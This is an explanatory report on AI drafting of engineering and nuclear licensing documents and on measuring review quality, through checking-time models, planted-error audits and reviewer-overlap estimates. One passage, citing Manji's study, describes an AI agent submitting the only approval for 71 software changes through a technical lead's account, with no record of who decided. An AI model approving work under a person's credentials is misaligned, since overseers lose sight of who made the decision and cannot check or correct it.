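The department plans to let AI write the drafts and have its experts refine and review them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for its licensing decisions. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, contrasts these deadlines with the seven years and $500 million that the reactor company NuScale needed. He reports that 95% of the exchanges between applicants and the NRC, in over 1,200 documents, raised nothing that blocked approval, and proposes that AI agents handle such exchanges.

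### A ban or controls

AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting. The institute gives its reasons in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). It argues that a licence application exists to show that "those responsible for the risks should understand and control them", so producing the text faster does not serve that purpose. It expects that a review careful enough to overcome automation bias and catch errors in fluent text would take longer than writing the document without AI. It also cites a 2025 NASA review that found no evidence that language models can write sound arguments for a safety case.

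The institute's accuracy figures are the weakest part of its case, because they come from 2024 and 2025 models. Its evidence on time is also dated. It cites an experiment by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI, but there were only nine of them and METR warned about how they were selected. Neither result is much evidence about licence applications.

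Even a perfectly accurate application is of little use if nobody at the power company can explain it. But this objection applies less to Gordian's chapter than to a hazard analysis that AI writes from scratch, because specialists had already done the reasoning in the chapter's source documents.

Supporters of AI drafting want controls. The department's principle is "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and Sinha Roy and colleagues call for systematic validation while firms adopt the tools in stages. The NRC describes its use of AI as "metered" and says its staff chatbot does not replace specialists, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). These controls depend on experts having enough time to validate the drafts, but none of these sources includes an estimate of how much time they need.

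### A model of checking time

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that any calculation of the time AI saves should subtract the time other people later spend on errors. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors, then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

The model treats checking as a search for an error that may not be there. B. O. Koopman worked out the mathematics for the US Navy in 1946 and later showed how to divide a limited search effort. Lijo credits him with both results.

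| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Lijo's example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the draft contains a defect | Varies |
| *V* | Minutes spent checking | The reviewer chooses |
| κ (kappa) | Average time to find a defect that is there | 5 minutes |
| *R* | Time to repair a defect | 10 minutes |
| *c* | Later cost of a defect that escapes | 600 minutes |

If the draft has a defect, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

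1 − e^(−*V*/κ).

Five minutes of checking finds 63% of defects, ten minutes 86% and fifteen minutes 95%.

Finding a defect saves 600 − 10 = 590 minutes. At the start of the check, the reviewer finds a defect that is there at a rate of one fifth per minute, so a minute of checking is worth *q* × 590 ÷ 5 minutes. That is more than the minute it costs if *q* is above

κ ÷ (*c* − *R*) = 5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85%.

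Below this threshold, checking does not pay. Above it, each minute without a find makes it less likely that a defect remains, so the next minute is worth less. The best time to stop is after

κ × ln(*q* ÷ threshold)

minutes. For a drafter that is wrong 10% of the time, this is about 12 minutes.

A reviewer who stops at that point lets defects through in 0.85% of drafts, whether the drafter is wrong 10% or 30% of the time. Above the threshold, a better drafter therefore shortens the check but doesn't reduce defects in the approved documents. Making defects easier to find shortens the check and lets fewer defects through. If source links and a calculation file that the reviewer can run cut κ from five minutes to two, defects get through in 0.34% of drafts, and the check takes 7 minutes instead of 12.

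Now suppose the reviewer believes that this drafter is wrong only 1% of the time. The check shrinks to less than a minute, which saves about 12 minutes, including repairs that the reviewer no longer makes. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with a defect, and the extra defects cost about 46 minutes per draft later. The net loss is

5 × (10 − 1 − ln 10) ≈ 33.5 minutes.

The loss from trusting a drafter too much is smaller if its true error rate is below about 8.5%, because the skipped check would have been short anyway. Assuming an error rate ten times too high loses only about 7 minutes, so a firm that is unsure should assume the higher rate.

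To stop checking altogether, a firm would need evidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. If it were exactly 0.85%, the chance of 352 clean drafts in a row would be

(1 − 0.0085)³⁵² ≈ 0.05.

So the firm has to check 352 drafts of the same kind without finding a defect before it can be 95% confident. If the software company replaces the AI model behind the tool, the count should start again.

### When an escaped error destroys a structure

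Six hundred minutes may be a reasonable estimate of the loss from a wrong figure in a routine report, but not from a structural failure. The loss of the Sleipner platform cost about $700 million, equivalent to 420 million minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Nobody died, so the example does not require putting a price on a life. Most escaped errors do not cause a disaster, so the middle row of the table assumes that one in a thousand does.

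| If a defect escapes | Cost in minutes | Checking pays above | Best checking time at a 10% error rate | Clean drafts needed before checking can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of rework | 600 | 0.85% | 12 minutes | 352 |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $700 million | 420,000 | 0.0012% | 45 minutes | About 250,000 |
| A certain loss of $700 million | 420 million | 1 in 84 million | 80 minutes | About 250 million |

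No firm will ever check 250,000 drafts of one kind, so for documents like these a good record can never justify skipping the check.

The checking times rise surprisingly little, because the formula assumes that a reviewer who looks for long enough will find any defect. Sleipner's reviewers spent far more than 80 minutes, and rereading the same pages would not have helped them. Suppose that one defect in five is invisible to the check. With a 10% error rate, 2% of drafts then keep a defect however long the reviewer looks. At the stakes in the middle row, that costs

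0.02 × 420,000 = 8,400 minutes,

or 140 hours per draft. A second check by another method that took 40 hours and found half of these defects would save 70 hours. When the stakes are high, extra hours are therefore better spent on a different check than on a longer one, which supports the British rule that a separate organisation must check complex bridges.

The exact minutes deserve little trust. The model allows only one defect per draft, but a 208-page chapter probably has many. It also assumes that repairs always work and counts all harm in minutes, although the people harmed are rarely the ones who saved the time. When Lijo tried other assumptions about how fast reviewers find defects, the formula for the best checking time no longer held, but too much trust still never made the work both faster and better. The paper is a single-author preprint, prepared with substantial help from Anthropic's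 Claude, and it does not test the model on people.

### An AI reviewer told the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. A smaller Claude model drafted one-page briefs, each with nine financial figures from company filings, and some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up any figure, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. Looking up all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile when more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of briefs are wrong.

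In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs were wrong.

| What Lijo told the reviewer | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs that went out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate, 30% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| A false rate, 3% | 29 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

When given the false rate of 3%, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later harm, using the values in its instructions. It was following those instructions sensibly, since a full check is worthwhile only when the rate is at least 4.5%. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

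Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and seven wrong briefs got through. A firm should leave a software company's accuracy claims out of an AI checker's instructions unless the firm has measured the software's accuracy on its own documents.

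One of the model's predictions, that the best checking time rises gradually with the error rate, did not hold. In that part of the experiment, 96% of the reviews checked either nothing or all nine figures. Nine lookups also covered the whole brief, so nothing could be missing or hidden the way it can be in an engineering document.

### What happens to review when output doubles

Human reviewers can also check too little because they have too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double its output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). The company reached the target ten months later, when the average active developer was writing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

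Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing, but reviewers with twice the load probably didn't read everything as carefully as before.

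The company's usual measures showed no problem, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that the reversal rate would miss many defects. The company may also have been reviewing more than it needed to. A software team can often undo a bad change in minutes, which a builder cannot do with a concrete pour. An escaped software error therefore often does little harm, and under Lijo's model such changes would need little checking.

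The study covers one company that was keen on AI and set no limit on AI spending, so other firms may change more slowly. Public code shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI, and that the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very active accounts cause it.

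Adding AI reviewers may not remove the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written changes either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, found no support for the idea that it does.

### Sorting documents and holding drafts

He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as writing capacity, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. An engineering firm can do this by sorting its documents, before anyone drafts them, by the worst harm that an error missed in review could cause.

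| Worst result of an escaped error | Examples | Check | When reviewers are full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies, or the structure or plant is lost | Beam connection, gas main work plan, reactor safety limit | The full reading procedure, plus an independent review by another method | Hold the draft and all work that depends on it |
| Weeks of rework or a large bill | Quantities for a steel order, pipe layout | One person recomputes the main results and traces the inputs | Hold the draft or hire another reviewer |
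| An hour or two of corrections | Meeting notes, cover letter | Software and AI checks, and a person reads a random sample | Release the draft, but keep reading the sample |

A good record can reduce checking only in the last row. If an escaped error takes up two hours, Lijo's threshold rises to about 4.5%, and 65 clean drafts are enough. The firm still has to estimate the error rate on its own documents, for example by planting errors.

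A document belongs in the same row as the most serious document that relies on it. Even a site visit report belongs in the first row if the foundation calculation takes the ground stiffness from it. Someone other than the originator should choose the row. Dave's proposal to let AI agents handle questions that don't block anything needs the same safeguard, because deciding that a question is harmless is itself a safety judgement.

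The number of drafts should depend on how many hours reviewers have. Suppose a thorough reviewer covers ten pages an hour. A 208-page chapter then takes about 21 hours, which may be all the time one engineer can give to reviewing in a week. A tool that writes a chapter a day produces five in a working week, so after ten weeks 40 chapters are unread.

To prevent this, the firm should not let anyone start a draft until a named reviewer has set aside the hours to check it. The delay does little harm when the draft takes only a day to write, and a draft written later will use newer loads and drawings. In the meantime, the reviewer can write down the results they expect.

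A fixed deadline makes this harder because time spent waiting counts against it. The firm then has to add qualified reviewers or reduce what it submits.

The person who manages the queue should also track the hours reviewers spend on each document. Reviewers under pressure can keep a queue short by approving faster. If the hours per document fall while the documents stay as long and as difficult, the firm should stop new drafts, even if the queue is empty.

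## Measuring how many errors the review misses

Hours per document show whether reviewers had time to check, but neither the hours nor the number of errors reported shows what the reviewers missed. Suppose a draft contains five errors. A reviewer who finds 70% of errors has only a 1 in 400 chance (0.3⁵) of finding none of them, while a reviewer who finds 10% has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). Both would find nothing in a draft without errors. The firm can therefore treat "no errors found" as good news only if it knows the reviewer's detection rate.

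Some firms check a review's result by comparing the number of errors it found with their usual number. As El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) explain in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, these firms take too many errors as a sign of a poor document and too few as a sign of a poor inspection. The comparison works badly after a switch to AI drafting, because better drafts and weaker reviews both lower the number of errors found.

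### Planting errors

A firm can measure the detection rate with *seeded errors*, which someone plants on purpose to see whether a review finds them. Mills, of IBM, proposed the method for software in 1972. Suppose a colleague plants 10 errors in a draft, and the reviewer finds 7 of them along with 21 real ones. If the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, those 21 are also 70% of the total:

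21 ÷ 0.7 = 30 real errors, so 9 are still in the draft.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. A reviewer with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93% could plausibly find 7 of 10, so the draft could contain between 23 and 60 real errors. Ten errors are also too many to plant in a short calculation. Planting one or two in each of many documents and adding up the results is better.

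The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. If the reviewer finds 70% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, the draft had 42 real errors and 21 remain, not 9. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports that people tend to plant simple faults, so this method has predicted the number of easy errors left in programs but not the number of hard ones.

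Aurigemma and Panko tested error detection on 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors by accident. Other students found 56% of these errors, about the same share as in experiments with planted errors. They found 69% of the slips in entering a formula but only 48% of the mistakes in planning the calculation. Two automatic checking tools usefully flagged an error in only 5 of 970 opportunities. Other tools of this type had found 80% or more of the planted errors in an earlier test, but most of those errors were of kinds the tools were built to catch.

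A firm that tests an AI checker with planted typing errors could be misled in the same way. It should plant copies of errors it found late on past projects, and include omissions, the only errors that every system missed in Litvak's benchmark. For the beam connection, the colleague could delete the twist, take the load from a superseded frame analysis, or use the higher bolt resistance even though the threads are in the shear plane.

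### Getting every planted error out again

A planted error that reaches the building site is as dangerous as any other. These steps keep it out:

1. Store the clean draft, record its code, and plant the errors only in a copy. The approval system should refuse to accept that copy.
2. Give two people outside the review a list of the planted errors, with the original wording of each passage.
3. Send the reviewer's comments to one of those two people until the check ends, so that nobody redesigns anything because of a planted error.
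4. Tell the reviewer which errors were planted, and apply the corrections of real errors to the clean draft.
5. Delete the copy, including from any folder that the firm's AI tools search.
6. Have conventional software compare the corrected draft with the clean one and search it for every item on the list. The approver signs only if each difference is a correction that the reviewer asked for.

Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, but not when. If managers use the results to punish people, colleagues will probably start to warn one another about planted errors.

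### Comparing two readers

The mathematician George Pólya suggested a method that needs no planted errors, which Klazar (2025) explains in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Suppose one reader finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reader found 8 of the first reader's 12, or two thirds. If that is the second reader's detection rate, the 10 errors on the second list are two thirds of the total:

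12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15 errors.

Together the readers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so about one remains.

This holds only if each reader's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other reader found it. Suppose the draft also leaves out five effects that neither reader thinks of. The readers' lists stay the same and the estimate is still 15, but the draft has 20 errors, six of which neither reader found.

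A shared AI tool makes this worse. Suppose the 8 common errors all came from an AI report that both readers had opened. Without it, one reader found 4 errors and the other found 2, with none in common. Pólya's formula would then require dividing by zero, but a variant by Chapman, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) sets out, adds one to each number and still works:

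(4 + 1) × (2 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) − 1 = 14 errors that the tool missed.

The readers found 6 of those, so about 8 remain instead of one. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, but it shows how overlap that comes from the software can make a draft look nearly clean. Each reader should finish a list of errors before opening any AI report, and the firm should use only those lists in the formula.

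Giving the readers different AI tools may not be enough, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

The estimate can also be too high when the two readers have different roles, such as builder and operator, because they look for different things and so find fewer of the same errors. Both readers need the same task for this measurement.

Even readers who work separately tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones. In *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) warned against assuming that all misprints are equally easy to find. In one plausible example, that assumption made the estimate of remaining errors 22 times too small.

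In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several such formulas on software requirements that professionals at NASA had reviewed. They already knew which defects the documents contained, so they could compare each estimate with the actual total. The estimates were usually too low, and none of the formulas was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. With four or five, the best were typically 5% to 16% off. A firm with two readers should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. A high estimate means the draft needs another check, but a low one doesn't show that few errors remain.

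Reviewers can also estimate their own detection rate. El Emam and colleagues asked 30 software engineers at Bosch to estimate theirs after an inspection, and the median error in the resulting defect totals was zero. Overestimates and underestimates balanced out, so individual estimates could still be wrong. The doctors who sent faulty AI-drafted replies while calling the drafts safe are another reason not to rely on self-assessment alone.

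### Planted errors in airports and hospitals

Airports have long tested screeners with the equivalent of planted errors. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. Nothing has to be removed afterward, because the weapon is only in the picture. The images also give screeners practice, which helps because people miss more weapons when weapons are rare. Engineers may need similar practice as AI drafts improve and errors become rarer.

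*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted images. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Screeners therefore probably find fewer than 88% of real weapons. The scores are still useful for comparing people, because screeners who find more planted images also do better in their certification tests.

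The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also tests its screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. *Aviation Security* (2016), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports in 2015. Screeners did worse than in the earlier tests by local TSA staff, who had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters began discussing the results with local managers more often, but GAO still asked for better tests in a later audit. In an engineering firm, someone from outside the reviewer's team should plant the errors.

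Stewart and Melchers planted errors for research, but no engineering office or regulator appears to have published results from planting them in its everyday reviews. The closest recent example is from radiotherapy, where a physicist checks each treatment plan before the patient receives radiation.

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to make plans for 20 prostate cancer patients and deliberately entered wrong data for five of them. Some of these plans had the wrong dose, and others had a 3 mm safety margin around the target when the instructions required 4 to 6 mm. Five physicists then checked all 20 plans.

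The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and raised no false alarms about the dose. Two never checked the margins. The other three caught every wrong margin, but they objected to 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct ones. A test that counted only the planted errors would have given these three a perfect score on margins, so a firm should also record how often reviewers object to something correct. In half of the plans, the name of the target area indicated whether the margin was standard, but this did not help.

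The study was small, but it led the team to redesign the form where users enter the margins. That is often a better response to a missed error than telling reviewers to try harder.

*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes an earlier test of such a system, with two results that a firm should expect in its own tests. No physicist who received scans with missing slices caught the error. In another part of the test, a radiation therapist named every planted error aloud, but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. A firm should therefore count an error as found only if the reviewer's decision would have stopped it.

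### Signs of a rubber-stamp review

Planting errors takes work, so a firm also needs cheaper signs that tell it where to plant them.

| Sign | Warning | How people can game it | A harder measure to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per page | A 200-page analysis approved in half an hour | Leave the file open during lunch | Ask for the reviewer's dated note of expected results |
| Share of documents approved without comment | The share rises, or one reviewer never comments | Add remarks about commas | Count only comments that changed a figure, limit or instruction |
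| Errors found on site | More errors per hundred documents | Fix them quietly, or record them as changes the client wanted | Have someone outside the project sort every question from site |

These signs become less useful once people have targets to meet. Briand and colleagues warn that a required number of defects tempts inspectors to find just enough to pass. They can also be ambiguous. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, which could mean closer reading or worse drafts. Errors found on site are the most direct evidence, but they can take years to appear. The I-35W bridge stood for about forty years with gusset plates that were too thin.

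Approval records can mislead too, because they may not show whether a person was involved. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 263 software changes at a small London company, each of which required approval from someone other than its author. For 71 of them, an AI agent submitted the only approval through the technical lead's account. Manji was the technical lead and had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

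In public software projects, people often don't review AI-written changes at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 such changes, and reviews only by AI for another 23%. An engineering firm should give AI tools their own accounts, without the right to approve anything.

### An audit for an office that has started drafting with AI

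A small office can compare its AI and human drafts over about three months:

1. Choose one type of document that the office produces often, such as connection calculations.
2. Draw lots to decide which 20 jobs AI drafts and which 20 a person drafts. Otherwise the easy jobs may all go to AI.
3. Put all the drafts in the same template and review them as usual. Keep a list of every error the reviewers find.
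4. After approval, but before anyone builds from the documents, have an engineer from another team or firm audit all 40. The auditor should not know who or what wrote each draft, and should recompute the main results from the drawings before reading it.
5. Sort the errors by type and by the harm they could do. Correct them, and look for the same error in similar documents that have already gone out.

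The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| | 20 AI drafts | 20 human drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the review found | 12 | 45 |
| Escaped errors the audit found | 12 | 15 |
| Detection rate of the review | 50% | 75% |
| Escaped errors per document | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The AI drafts look slightly better per document, but the reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors in them. If the office uses the time it saves to produce twice as many documents, 24 errors escape review instead of 15. The office should change how reviewers check AI drafts before it increases output. The true detection rates are probably lower than the table shows, because the auditor misses errors too.

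The difference between 12 escaped errors and 15 could easily be chance, and the office would need about 240 drafts of each kind to detect a difference that small. Twenty of each can reveal only a large difference, such as 5 against 15. The office should therefore repeat the audit and add up the results, but restart the AI count whenever the tool's model changes. It should act on a serious error without waiting for the totals. For example, one missing twist in 20 AI drafts is enough reason to check every other connection the tool has drafted.
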